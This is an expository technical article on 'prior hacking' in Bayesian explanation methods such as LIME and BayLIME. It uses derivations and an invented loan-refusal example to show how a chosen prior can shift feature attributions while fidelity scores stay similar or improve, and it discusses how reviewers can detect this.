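# Prior hacking in Bayesian explanation methods: how the choice of prior can produce a desired explanation

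## How a Bayesian local explainer works and where the prior enters

Prior hacking is choosing a Bayesian prior for the result it yields rather than the evidence behind it. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone expects a quantity to be before seeing the data. In explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of complex models, the quantity is the importance of each input to one decision, such as how much an applicant's income counted when a bank's model refused a loan. Some explanation methods combine measurements of the model with a prior about these importances, so whoever sets the prior influences the explanation.

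A local explainer explains a single prediction by fitting a much simpler model to the original model's behaviour near the input for that prediction. It treats the original model as a black box, meaning that it can send the model inputs but not look inside it. The provider produces the explanation, and the reviewer (a regulator, a court's expert, sometimes the applicant) has to decide whether to accept it.

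### From one prediction to a list of coefficients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known local explainer. LIME makes altered copies, called perturbations, of the input that needs explaining. For a text, it drops some of the words. For an image, it greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and for a row in a table, it draws new values for the columns.

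LIME then sends every perturbation to the black box and records the output, for instance the predicted probability of default. The number of perturbations, n, affects how long an explanation takes because each one requires a run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations, but about ten minutes for each prediction of a large image classifier.

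Next come the weights. A perturbation that resembles the original input should count for more than a distant one, so LIME gives each a weight

w = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. An exact copy gets a weight of 1. With a small σ, anything much altered gets a weight close to nothing.

LIME now fits a linear model, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error Σ wᵢ(f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))², where f(zᵢ) is the black box's output for perturbation i and g(zᵢ) is the linear model's. The coefficients are the explanation. If the feature "employed for less than a year" has a coefficient of 0.3, its presence adds about 0.3 to the predicted probability of default near this applicant. The data estimate, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of coefficients that the perturbations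 alone would give.

The perturbations are random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows two LIME explanations of one image, produced with only the random seed changed. Their Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical explanations, stayed below 0.4 even with 16,384 perturbations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, lists instability among five standing problems, alongside poor fidelity and the computation the queries require. Reducing this instability is the legitimate reason to use a prior, which stays the same from run to run and so steadies the result. It helps most when running many queries is impractical.

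KernelSHAP, the main alternative to LIME, runs the same kind of regression with different weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced LIME's distance weights with weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors by a rule from game theory. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP does not penalize the size of the coefficients.

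### The prior already inside LIME

By default, LIME fits its linear model by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a constant r times the sum of the squared coefficients. The documentation of scikit-learn's *Ridge*, the standard Python routine for this, lists a default of 1.0 for r. This penalty makes the coefficients smaller than they would be if the model were fitted to the perturbations alone.

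This penalty is a prior under another name, and the derivation is short. Suppose the black box's output for perturbation i scatters around the linear model with Gaussian noise of variance 1/(αwᵢ). The parameter α is the noise precision, and a higher value gives the queries more influence. Suppose also that, before any query, each coefficient β has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior strength. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of the coefficients after combining the two. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

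−(α/2) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² − (λ/2) Σ βⱼ²

where xᵢ is perturbation i and yᵢ the black box's output for it. The most probable coefficients are those that maximise this expression. Multiply it by −2/α and the task becomes minimising the weighted squared error plus (λ/α) Σ βⱼ², which is ridge regression with r = λ/α. (The scikit-learn documentation happens to call r "alpha". It is not the α here.)

An analyst who runs plain LIME uses a prior centred on zero, even if they believe that no prior is involved. In effect, they assume that no feature matters until the queries provide evidence that it does. This assumption can strongly affect the explanation. Tan and colleagues calculated the weights for an image of 20 patches at LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25. A perturbation that hides half the patches gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and one that hides a single patch gets about 10⁻⁷. Random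 perturbations almost never hide so few patches, so the squared-error term is close to zero. The penalty then dominates and the coefficients shrink towards zero.

Ridge regression is poorly suited to producing a particular explanation, however, because its penalty applies equally to every feature and is always centred at zero. Raising r can weaken an explanation, but it offers no direct way to rank one chosen feature above the others.

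### BayLIME and the movable centre

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, let the user put the centre of the prior anywhere. Their linear model has the same Gaussian noise as above, and the coefficients have a Gaussian prior with mean μ0 and precision λ. The explanation shown to the user is the posterior mean:

posterior mean = (λI + αXᵀWX)⁻¹ (λμ0 + αXᵀWy)

Here X is the matrix of perturbations, one per row, y is the vector of the black box's outputs, W is the diagonal matrix of closeness weights, and I is the identity matrix. When μ0 is zero, the formula reduces to LIME's ridge regression.

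The matrices hide how simple this is. Zhao and colleagues reduce the formula to an input with one feature, where every perturbation has the same weight w:

posterior mean = [λ/(λ+k)]·μ0 + [k/(λ+k)]·(data estimate), with k = α·w·n

The explanation is a weighted average of the prior expectation and the query results. Strictly, k is α·w times the sum of the squared feature values. For numerical columns in a table, LIME draws those values from a standard normal distribution, whose mean square is 1, so the sum is close to n. For image patches that LIME switches on or off at random, the mean square is one half, which halves k.

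The prior mean μ0 has the same units as the coefficient, so it is an explanation written in advance. The prior strength λ expresses how firmly the user holds to that mean. Zhao and colleagues suggest reading λ as the number of data points behind the expectation, but this is literally true only when α and w both equal 1. With α at 10 and w at 1, a λ of 50 carries the same weight as five queries.

Only the ratio of λ to k affects the mix, so halving either α or the number of queries changes it exactly as doubling λ does. A reviewer who examined the prior closely but accepted the noise precision α as a technical setting would have checked only one of two equivalent controls.

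When λ is close to zero, the prior is nearly flat and the explanation is approximately the data estimate. When k is close to zero, because there are very few queries or because α or w is tiny, the explanation is approximately μ0 and the black box's behaviour has almost no influence on it. For any fixed λ, enough queries will make the prior's influence negligible, but this is less of a safeguard if the same party chooses both λ and n.

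The formula also runs backwards. To make the explanation come out at some target value t, rearrange it:

μ0 = t + (k/λ)·(t − data estimate)

The matrix version allows the same step for all the coefficients together, so for any λ above zero and any desired explanation, there is a prior mean that produces it. How odd that prior looks depends on the ratio of k to λ. If k is twenty times λ, the prior mean has to overshoot the target by twenty times the gap between the target and the data estimate, and a reviewer who saw it would probably ask questions. If k equals λ, it overshoots by the gap once. A provider can also choose a modest-looking μ0 somewhat beyond the target and solve for λ instead. Both methods use ordinary algebra on the published formula and require only that the provider run the queries before settling the prior.

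BayLIME has three settings, which differ in who supplies the parameters.

| Setting | Prior mean μ0 | Prior strength λ | Noise precision α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | zero for every feature | software, from the queries | software, from the queries |
| Partial informative | user | user | software, from the queries |
| Full informative | user | user | user |

When the software supplies a value, it starts from a guess and adjusts it repeatedly until it can't make the observed outputs any more probable. In the non-informative setting, nobody can steer the explanation through the prior, though they can still choose the kernel width and the number of queries. In the full setting, the user controls the whole mixture. In the partial setting, the automatic α gives little protection, because a provider can run the tool once, note the resulting α, and pick λ to suit. With either informative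 setting, the method's safety depends on where the user got μ0 and λ.

### How people score an explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the black box does, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as the most important property. Several scores are meant to measure it, and they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

The most immediate measure of faithfulness is the squared error between the linear model's outputs and the black box's on the perturbations used in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating faithfulness on these perturbations and showing the result to the user. If the error is weighted the same way as in the fit, no prior can give a lower error than the data estimate, which is by definition the set of coefficients that minimizes it.

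The second score is the squared error on fresh perturbations. After the fit, someone draws new altered copies of the input, queries the black box on them and compares its outputs with the linear model's predictions. This test is fairer because a linear model can match one batch of queries partly by luck. A prior can improve this score when there are few queries, because the data estimate then has a lot of sampling noise and averaging it with a fixed value may bring it closer to the black box's real local behaviour. The score is calculated from the final coefficients, so it can't show why someone chose the prior.

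The deletion and insertion tests use only the explanation's ranking of the features. Deletion removes the features one at a time, from most to least important, and tracks the black box's probability for its original prediction. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the probability drops early, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so a large area is good. Halving the top feature's coefficient changes neither score as long as the feature stays on top, even if it would give a reader a different impression of why the bank refused the loan.

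### What counts as prior hacking

Whether a choice of prior counts as hacking depends on the reason for it. Two analysts might both enter a prior mean of 0.2 for length of employment, one because earlier explanations of similar applicants averaged 0.2, and the other because it was the eighth value tried and the first to give a presentable result. Only the second analyst has hacked the prior, but the software produces the same explanation for both, so a reader can't tell from the output which analyst did it.

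An informative prior is not suspect in itself. BayLIME is designed to use such priors, and ignoring good evidence about a model would not make an explanation more honest. A prior can also be wrong without being hacked. An analyst may take μ0 from a usually reliable source that happens to be wrong this time. The explanation will mislead, but the error is as likely to hurt the provider's case as to help it, whereas a hacked prior errs in the direction someone wanted. Zhao and colleagues call it "cheating" to judge a prior by whether people like the resulting explanation.

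Prior hacking also differs from the better-studied attacks on explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, report that adversarial manipulation can produce arbitrary importance maps while barely changing the prediction. Attacks that tamper with the model or the input leave evidence there. A prior hacker changes neither the black box nor the applicant's data, and the explainer runs exactly as its documentation describes.

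A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations that aren't Bayesian, but the prior is a more convenient tool than other settings. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and Zhao and colleagues accept that changing LIME's kernel width can easily reverse an explanation. A provider who changes the kernel width, though, has to try different values, and none of them may produce the explanation they want. With a prior, they can start from that explanation and calculate the setting that produces it. They can also justify the prior as domain knowledge, since that is what it is supposed to contain.

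At least three kinds of people can hack the prior. The model's owner has the most obvious motive. A lender, for example, might rather show income than postcode as the reason for a refusal. An analyst may do it without fully realizing it, by running the explainer, disliking the result, deciding that the prior must have been wrong, and running it again with a different one. This is still prior hacking, because the result drove the choice of prior. The supplier of the explanation tool can do it with the least notice, because a default prior biases every explanation that clients produce with the tool, and the clients may never look at it.

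Statisticians worried about rigged priors long before anyone built Bayesian explainers. The usual comparison is with p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. An online textbook chapter, *What NOT to do when considering priors*, makes that comparison and warns students against adjusting a prior to the observed data to get a desired result. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) argues against Bayesian methods as a cure for p-hacking because a prior gives the researcher "even more discretion". The blog post *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) asks whether Bayesians would have to report changing a prior, and questions how a prior chosen after seeing the data can represent information separate from those data. Both problems can arise with explainers, because a provider can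 privately query its own model as often as it likes.

Calculating backwards from a conclusion to a prior has an honest use in statistics. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) addresses the statistician I. J. Good's question of which prior, combined with the data, leads to a specified posterior. Believers in extrasensory perception and sceptics will never agree on a starting prior, but an analyst can publish the prior that a given conclusion would require and let each reader judge whether anyone could reasonably hold it. A prior hacker does the same calculation but publishes only the conclusion. For ordinary experiments, *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends that researchers register their prior odds in advance, partly to remove the temptation to tweak them afterwards.

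Some of the literature that sounds closest to prior hacking is about a different problem. Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, simulated researchers who peek at their data, drop a condition, drop outliers and pick among outcome measures. They reached a false positive 20.1% of the time under a conventional test at the 1% level and 20.8% of the time under a common Bayesian threshold. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, disputed the belief that Bayesian analysis is immune. Both papers give good reason not to assume a method is safe because it is Bayesian. But Simonsohn's simulated researchers select data and leave the prior alone, so his figures don't measure how much a rigged prior can change a result.

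The standard defence is that a prior is risky to manipulate because it is an explicit assumption that anyone who reads the analysis can see. This seems broadly right for a scientific paper with published code, but the defence is weak for a refused applicant, who receives a short list of reasons without the μ0, λ or data estimate to compare them with.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that rigs the prior of a Bayesian explainer and measures the effect, either for BayLIME or for BayesLIME, a related method with a prior on the explanation's error. Such an experiment may exist under another name, because a repeat check in October 2026 used only general web and preprint searches for "prior hacking" and did not search for attacks on these two tools.

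## A refused loan: moving the explanation while fidelity improves

Suppose a bank's model has refused a loan, and the bank must tell the applicant why. Postcode counted most in the decision, but the bank would prefer to name the debt ratio (the applicant's debts divided by income). Because the bank produces its explanations with BayLIME, it can choose a prior. The case is invented, and its numbers are calculated from published formulas; nobody has measured them on a real lender's model. Knab and colleagues list loan approvals, along with medical diagnoses and legal judgments, as decisions for which people increasingly demand explanations.

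### One false prior among ten

The model takes ten numerical features, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Postcode enters as a score, say the district's past default rate. LIME's Python package sorts numerical features into quartiles by default, according to its documentation. The bank switches this off. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that a coefficient is then a local slope per standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.10 for postcode means that a score one standard deviation higher raises the predicted probability of default by 0.10.

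Near this applicant, postcode's true coefficient is 0.10 and the debt ratio's is 0.06. None of the other eight coefficients exceeds 0.03. "True" means the value the explainer would converge to with unlimited queries. The bank makes n = 100 queries, each with closeness weight w = 1, and the noise precision α is 10, so k = α·w·n = 1,000. For simplicity, suppose the data estimates for postcode and debt ratio from these queries equal their true values.

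A hundred queries is low but plausible. Zhao and colleagues had to limit n to around 100 to explain an image classification within 20 seconds, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 perturbations per explanation. LIME's default for tables is 5,000, and with that many the bank would need a prior 50 times as strong for the same effect. Setting w to 1 overstates the queries' influence, because real weights are lower, and Tan and colleagues found that for images they can be close to zero.

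The value of α matters more. An α of 10 implies a noise variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32, which is large for a probability. Since the black box isn't random, this "noise" is the part of its behaviour that a straight line misses. An α of 10 therefore describes a model that is far from linear around this applicant.

Because the explainer perturbs the ten features independently, the matrix XᵀWX is close to n times the identity matrix, and BayLIME's matrix formula splits into ten copies of the one-feature formula. The bank sets λ = 2,000. Each coefficient is then two-thirds prior mean and one-third data estimate. For nine features the bank enters accurate prior means. For postcode it enters zero:

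postcode = (2/3)·0 + (1/3)·0.10 = 0.033

debt ratio = (2/3)·0.06 + (1/3)·0.06 = 0.060

The explanation now puts the debt ratio first, at nearly twice the weight of postcode. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) studies ridge regression with a nonzero target, where the method subtracts the prior's predictions from the outputs and fits the coefficients to what is left. The bank's prior assigns postcode zero weight, so the full 0.10 is left to fit, and the penalty shrinks it to a third of that. The prior already accounts for the debt ratio's whole effect, so there is nothing left to shrink.

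The bank can easily obtain the nine accurate prior means because it owns the model and can run 5,000 private queries, enough to estimate each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.0045. It would also learn from these queries that postcode's coefficient is 0.10. It could defend postcode's prior mean of zero by citing a design document that says the model should ignore location.

The prior strength isn't extreme either. With α at 10, a λ of 2,000 gives the prior the weight of 200 queries, and Zhao and colleagues used the same ratio of λ to α in some of their experiments. The prior is still strong, since it puts postcode's coefficient at zero with a standard deviation of 0.022. The true value lies four and a half standard deviations away, which a check for prior-data conflict could detect.

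### Working back from the wanted coefficient

The bank didn't have to stumble on these settings. It could have picked a target t for postcode and used the rearranged formula:

μ0 = t + (k/λ)·(t − data estimate)

With t = 0.033 and k/λ = 0.5, this gives 0.033 + 0.5·(0.033 − 0.10), which is zero. Other targets and other strengths need other prior means:

| Target for postcode | Prior mean at λ = 2,000 | Prior mean at λ = 500 | Prior mean at λ = 50 |
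|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| 0.033 | 0 | −0.10 | −1.30 |
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| −0.03 | −0.095 | −0.29 | −2.63 |

With the explanation in the last row, the applicant would learn that living in a high-default district slightly helped. At λ = 50 the prior means are absurd, because with a slope of −2, an increase of one standard deviation would lower a probability by 2. At λ = 2,000 they look harmless, and a prior mean of zero is about as modest as possible. If the bank fixes the mean at zero and only wants postcode to fall below the debt ratio, any λ above 667 is enough.

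*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* derives the same formula for the mean of a normal distribution. The prior mean equals the posterior mean times the posterior precision, minus the observation times its precision, all divided by the prior precision. Substituting λ + k, k and λ for the three precisions gives the line above. The paper also reports that O'Hagan and Forster objected to this reversal in a 2004 textbook because it permits "cheating", meaning the choice of a prior to reach a desired posterior, while Cox and others replied that cheating is not inevitable. Both seem right, and the bank's use is the kind O'Hagan and Forster objected to.

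### Error on the queries already made

A reviewer who suspects a problem will probably ask how well the explanation fits the model. The answer depends on which queries the bank uses to measure the fit.

On the 100 queries behind the explanation, a prior can only make the fit worse. Call the data estimate b and let β be any other set of coefficients. Then

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢb)² + (β − b)ᵀXᵀWX(β − b)

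This follows from writing each error yᵢ − xᵢβ as (yᵢ − xᵢb) + xᵢ(b − β) and squaring it. The weighted cross terms sum to a multiple of XᵀW(y − Xb), which is zero because b minimises the weighted squared error. The right side is therefore the smallest possible error plus a weighted sum of squares, and that sum can't be negative.

In the loan example XᵀWX is n times the identity, so the average error per query rises by the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. Postcode moved by 0.067, which adds 0.0044. The prior also moves the other coefficients, since it pulls each one two-thirds of the way from its noisy data estimate to its true value. Averaged over many possible batches of 100 queries, the error goes up from 0.0900 to 0.0989. (It starts below the noise variance of 0.1 because ten free coefficients fit a tenth of the noise by luck.)

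An honest prior also raises this error, so the increase alone doesn't show that the bank manipulated its explanation. With accurate prior means for all ten features, the error would be 0.0944. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026), which allows shrinkage toward any reference vector, not just zero, notes that ridge regression deliberately accepts a higher training error. A reviewer who rejected every explanation with a higher error than the data estimate would therefore reject every informative prior, which would make BayLIME useless.

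People usually see the error in the form of a local R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the simple model reproduces. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the formula:

R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − h̄)²

where hᵢ is the black box's output, gᵢ the simple model's output, and h̄ the weighted mean of the hᵢ. LIME's package returns an R² with each explanation. In the loan example the false prior would lower it by at most 0.08 on the queries used, and a reviewer who sees only the final figure has nothing to compare it with. Low values are also common. Tan and colleagues show an image for which LIME's R² is close to zero with no one interfering.

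Patel's experiment gives some empirical support for the view that R² is a poor warning sign that an explanation has changed, though it involved no prior. He trained a random forest on census data to predict who earns over $50,000, froze it, and rounded each person's age to one of 3, 5 or 10 values before the forest received it. LIME explained the same 120 people under every condition. Its local R² stayed almost constant while its coefficients moved. The evidence would be stronger if the coefficients had moved further.

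In four of the six rounding schemes, the coefficient for age changed no more than it did when Patel re-ran LIME with a new random seed, so the evidence for the finding comes mainly from the other two.

### Error on fresh queries

A more careful reviewer asks for the error on fresh perturbations, and here the false prior improves the result.

The expected squared error on a fresh query is the noise variance plus an excess. With independent standardised features, the excess is the sum of the ten estimated coefficients' expected squared distances from their true values. With no prior, each estimate has a sampling variance of 1/k = 0.001, so the excess is 0.0100.

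With λ at 2,000, each coefficient keeps only a third of its sampling error, so its variance falls to a ninth, and the ten variances add up to 0.0011. The postcode coefficient is also off by 0.067 on average, which adds 0.0044 when squared. The total is 0.0056, a little over half of what it was. This is the bias-variance trade-off. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that raising the penalty from zero in ordinary ridge regression increases the bias and reduces the variance.

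Here are the three priors side by side, with averages over many batches of queries:

| Prior | Postcode's coefficient | Error on the queries used | Excess error on fresh queries | Total error on fresh queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1100 |
| False for postcode, accurate for nine | 0.033 | 0.0989 | 0.0056 | 0.1056 |
| Accurate for all ten | 0.100 | 0.0944 | 0.0011 | 0.1011 |

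The nine accurate priors together remove 0.0080 of excess error, while the false one adds 0.0036. Four accurate priors would exactly offset the false one, so the bank has five more than it needs. It can truthfully say that its prior cut the excess error by 44%, but the claim would still mislead, because none of the improvement comes from the part of the explanation about postcode.

The fair comparison is with an honest prior, which would leave an excess of 0.0011. The bank's excess is five times as large because it entered zero for postcode. But only someone with an honest prior for postcode can make this comparison, and the bank won't volunteer one.

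In practice, a reviewer sees the excess only as part of a total that includes the noise variance of 0.1. That total falls from 0.1100 to 0.1056, or by 4%, and the gain in R² is below 0.04. Even if both explanations are scored on the same fresh queries, about 770 queries are needed for the gain to reach twice its standard error. The bank would therefore be unwise to advertise the improvement. The small difference still helps the bank, because a reviewer with a few dozen fresh queries will find no sign that the explanation got worse.

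The hacked explanation is also more stable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting goodness of fit and checking stability across random seeds. Across batches of queries, the standard deviation of postcode's coefficient is 0.032 without a prior and 0.011 with the bank's prior. Without a prior, sampling noise puts the debt ratio above postcode in about 19% of batches. The debt ratio ranks higher in fewer than 1% of batches with an honest prior and in about 96% with the bank's prior. A reviewer who re-ran the explainer with the bank's settings would therefore nearly always see the debt ratio ranked above postcode.

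### How much distortion the score permits

A false prior can reduce the expected error even without accurate priors beside it, if the user gives it little weight. Iwasawa (2025), in *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation*, proves a general version of this for estimates that shrink toward a target the user chooses. For any true value, some range of small penalties gives a lower expected squared error than no penalty, whether or not the target is correct. The proof covers a broad class of nonlinear models and uses an approximation to the error. The range depends on the true value, so he doesn't offer a single penalty that lowers the error for every true value.

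For the loan the range is easy to work out. If d is the distance between postcode's prior mean and its true coefficient, the prior lowers postcode's own share of the error as long as

λ < 2/(d² − 1/k)

With d = 0.10 and k = 1,000, the limit is 222. At that strength, postcode's coefficient is still 0.082, well above the debt ratio's. A false prior alone would therefore not have reversed the ranking without raising the error. The bank could go further only because BayLIME applies the same λ to every feature, so the strength that distorts postcode's coefficient also removes noise from the other nine.

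The choice of λ gives the bank a further excuse. Nobody knows the best penalty in advance, and *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes the usual practice, which is to estimate the prediction error on left-out data or by cross-validation and pick λ accordingly. Suppose the bank enters its ten prior means and then tunes λ by the book:

| λ | Postcode's coefficient | Excess error, false prior for postcode | Excess error, all ten accurate |
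|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 667 | 0.060 | 0.0052 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.0056 | 0.0011 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.0072 | 0.0003 |

The excess is lowest at λ = 1,000, where postcode already sits below the debt ratio. The bank could report that it chose the prior strength purely to maximise fidelity, and this would be true. With a false mean in place, standard tuning gives the wrong ranking. (A real cross-validation with 100 queries would be noisy and might land some way from 1,000.)

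The bank cannot remove postcode from the explanation entirely and still improve the score, whatever λ it chooses. Removal would move postcode's weight by 0.10 and add 0.0100 in squared bias, which equals the entire excess error of the explanation without a prior. The bank could do it with twenty features if nineteen had accurate priors.

The example also depends heavily on α. If the black box were closer to linear, with α = 100, the data estimates would be ten times as precise and their total excess would be 0.0010. Moving postcode below the debt ratio requires an excess of at least 0.0016, so the reversal would make fidelity worse, and fresh queries would provide evidence against the bank. Better fidelity can conceal a false prior only where the data estimate is noisy. Unfortunately, that is also where an informative prior is most useful to an honest analyst.

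For simplicity, the calculation also treats the ten features as exactly uncorrelated across the hundred perturbations. In real random draws they correlate a little by chance, which raises the excess without a prior from 0.0100 to about 0.0112 and makes the bank's prior look slightly better still.

The deletion test would also detect the change, but only faintly. Suppose deletion resets a feature to its average, and an applicant is one standard deviation above average on both postcode and debt ratio. Removing the debt ratio first lowers the predicted probability by 0.06, whereas removing postcode first would have lowered it by 0.10. The curves meet again once both features are removed, so over ten equal steps the area under the curve differs by 0.004. Some other scores include the prior, which raises a separate problem.

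### Near-duplicate features

If two features almost always move together, the bank can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of fidelity. Suppose one of the other eight features is a house-price index for the district, coded so that low prices give a high score, and its correlation with the postcode score is 0.98. The model does not use the index, so the index's true coefficient is zero. The bank wants an explanation that gives 0.02 to postcode and 0.08 to house prices, and so appears to be about the property market.

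Moving an amount δ of credit from postcode to house prices changes the simple model's output by δ times the difference between the two features. For standardised features with correlation ρ, the mean square of that difference is 2(1 − ρ), so the extra squared error is

2δ²(1 − ρ)

With δ = 0.08 and ρ = 0.98, this is 0.00026. If the features were independent, the same transfer would add an error of 0.0128, fifty times as much. A reviewer who tolerates an extra error of 0.0001 allows a transfer of 0.05 between the near-duplicates, but only 0.007 between independent features.

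A much weaker prior is also enough. The 100 queries contain plenty of information about the sum of the two coefficients but very little about how that sum is split between them. In place of k = 1,000, the relevant figures are 1,980 for the sum and 20 for the difference. *Ridge Regularization* describes how shrinkage is strongest along the directions in which the data vary least. With λ = 100, a twentieth of the strength used before, prior means of 0.004 for postcode and 0.096 for house prices yield coefficients of 0.02 and 0.08 when the data estimates are 0.10 and 0. The same λ would move an independent feature's coefficient only an eleventh of the way to its prior mean.

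The bank has a legitimate reason to use a prior here. Without one, sampling noise gives each of the two coefficients a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is larger than postcode's whole coefficient, so the split between them would be meaningless. A prior settles the split, and the bank chooses which prior to use.

Whether the result is false depends partly on what an explanation is for. Patel recalls a dispute over whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data. The bank's version is wrong for someone who wants to know what the model computes, since changing the house-price index alone would not change the decision. Someone interested in patterns among real applicants, who rarely differ on one feature without the other, has less reason to object. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination by postcode presumably wants to know what the model computes.

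A similar problem arises in fairwashing, the practice of making a model look fairer than it is. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that many simple models can imitate a black box about equally well but differ in how fair they look, which a provider can exploit when its interests diverge from the recipient's. It cites a proposal to measure how widely fairness varies among imitations of similar fidelity. For the loan, a reviewer could measure how widely postcode's coefficient varies in the same way, and would find a wide range.

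LIME's default sampler prevents this because it draws each numerical feature separately, so the perturbed postcode and house-price scores are uncorrelated, however closely correlated they are among real applicants. The bank would need a sampler that preserves correlations, and researchers have developed such samplers for good reasons. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) presents one for images that accounts for the correlation between patches, and *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (2020) offers dependent sampling for images and text. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) proposes a variant for correlated features because independent perturbation can produce unrealistic inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that ignoring the dependencies can make explanations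 inconsistent.

So a reviewer shouldn't treat a correlation-preserving sampler as suspicious in itself, but should examine the priors more carefully when a provider uses one. Insisting on independent perturbation also carries a risk, because it can produce unrealistic inputs. Patel points to earlier work in which an adversary exploited a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide the model's bias behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

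### When the software fits the noise precision

So far the bank has supplied α itself. In BayLIME's partial setting, the software instead fits α to the queries, and the fitted value changes with the prior in a way that favours the bank.

In the loan example, with λ fixed, the fitted value satisfies

α = (n − 10s) / Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)²

where β is the posterior mean and s = k/(λ + k) is the share of each coefficient that comes from the queries. Both depend on α in turn. A false prior pulls β away from the data estimate and enlarges the errors in the denominator. The fitted α falls, and k falls with it. The prior then gets a larger share of the mixture, which pulls β a little further. In effect, the software treats the disagreement between prior and queries as evidence that the queries are noisy.

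With the bank's numbers the effect is tiny, because the noise is already large and one misplaced coefficient adds little to it. Using average errors, the fitted α is 10.0 with no prior, 10.2 with an honest one and 9.8 with the false one. Postcode's coefficient is 0.0328, compared with 0.0333 when α is fixed at 10.

The feedback is strong when the black box is nearly linear. Suppose the noise variance is 0.001, so the correct α is 1,000, and the bank raises λ to 200,000 to keep the prior's two-thirds share. The false prior then causes most of the error, so the fitted α drops to about 99 and postcode's coefficient falls to 0.005, compared with 0.033 if α were fixed. But the bank can no longer use fidelity to defend the explanation, because the total error on fresh queries is 0.0101, about nine times the 0.0011 without a prior.

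## Priors borrowed from other tools: the BayLIME experiments

The refused-loan example was only arithmetic. The fullest measurements of how informative priors affect real explanations come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested BayLIME on house prices, breast-cancer records and images in a paper accepted by the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2021. They took every prior from another source: earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs, a different explanation method, or a tool that searches neural networks for backdoors. They never tried a deliberately false prior, but their experiments show which quality scores an informative prior improves, and for most of these scores we can work out whether a false prior would have improved them too.

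### Agreement between repeated runs

Zhao and colleagues explained the same prediction of a Boston house price 200 times and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the 200 feature rankings agreed. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They set each feature's prior mean to its average importance in LIME explanations of similar cases, and used the number of those cases as λ.

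LIME's rankings agreed poorly below about 200 perturbations, and BayLIME in its non-informative setting did no better. Agreement was higher with an informative prior, and higher still when λ/α was 200 instead of 20.

None of this depends on the prior being true. In the one-feature formula, the data estimate varies from run to run with variance 1/k, provided that the noise precision α is right. The variance of the explanation is then

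k/(λ + k)²

and μ0 does not appear in it. Someone who made up the prior mean would get coefficients that scatter exactly as little as those from an honest prior of the same strength.

This formula also accounts for an oddity in the results. With an informative prior, agreement sometimes fell as the number of perturbations grew, reached a low point, and then climbed again. With very few queries the explanation is nearly all prior, which never changes, and with very many the data estimate hardly changes either. The scatter is largest in between, where k equals λ. If every query has a weight of 1, that means 20 perturbations at a λ/α of 20, and 200 at a λ/α of 200. (Kendall's W looks only at ranks, so its low point may fall somewhat elsewhere.)

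Kendall's W can be higher with a false prior than with a true one. Suppose three features all have a true coefficient of 0.05, with k = 1,000 and λ = 2,000 as in the loan example. An accurate prior leaves the three tied, so noise determines their order and W is close to 0. A false prior of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 separates them so well that neighbouring features swap ranks in only about 1% of runs, and W is close to 1. Zhao and colleagues added a second measure that gives more weight to changes in the ranks of important features, and it showed a similar pattern. It has the same limitation because it also compares explanations only with one another.

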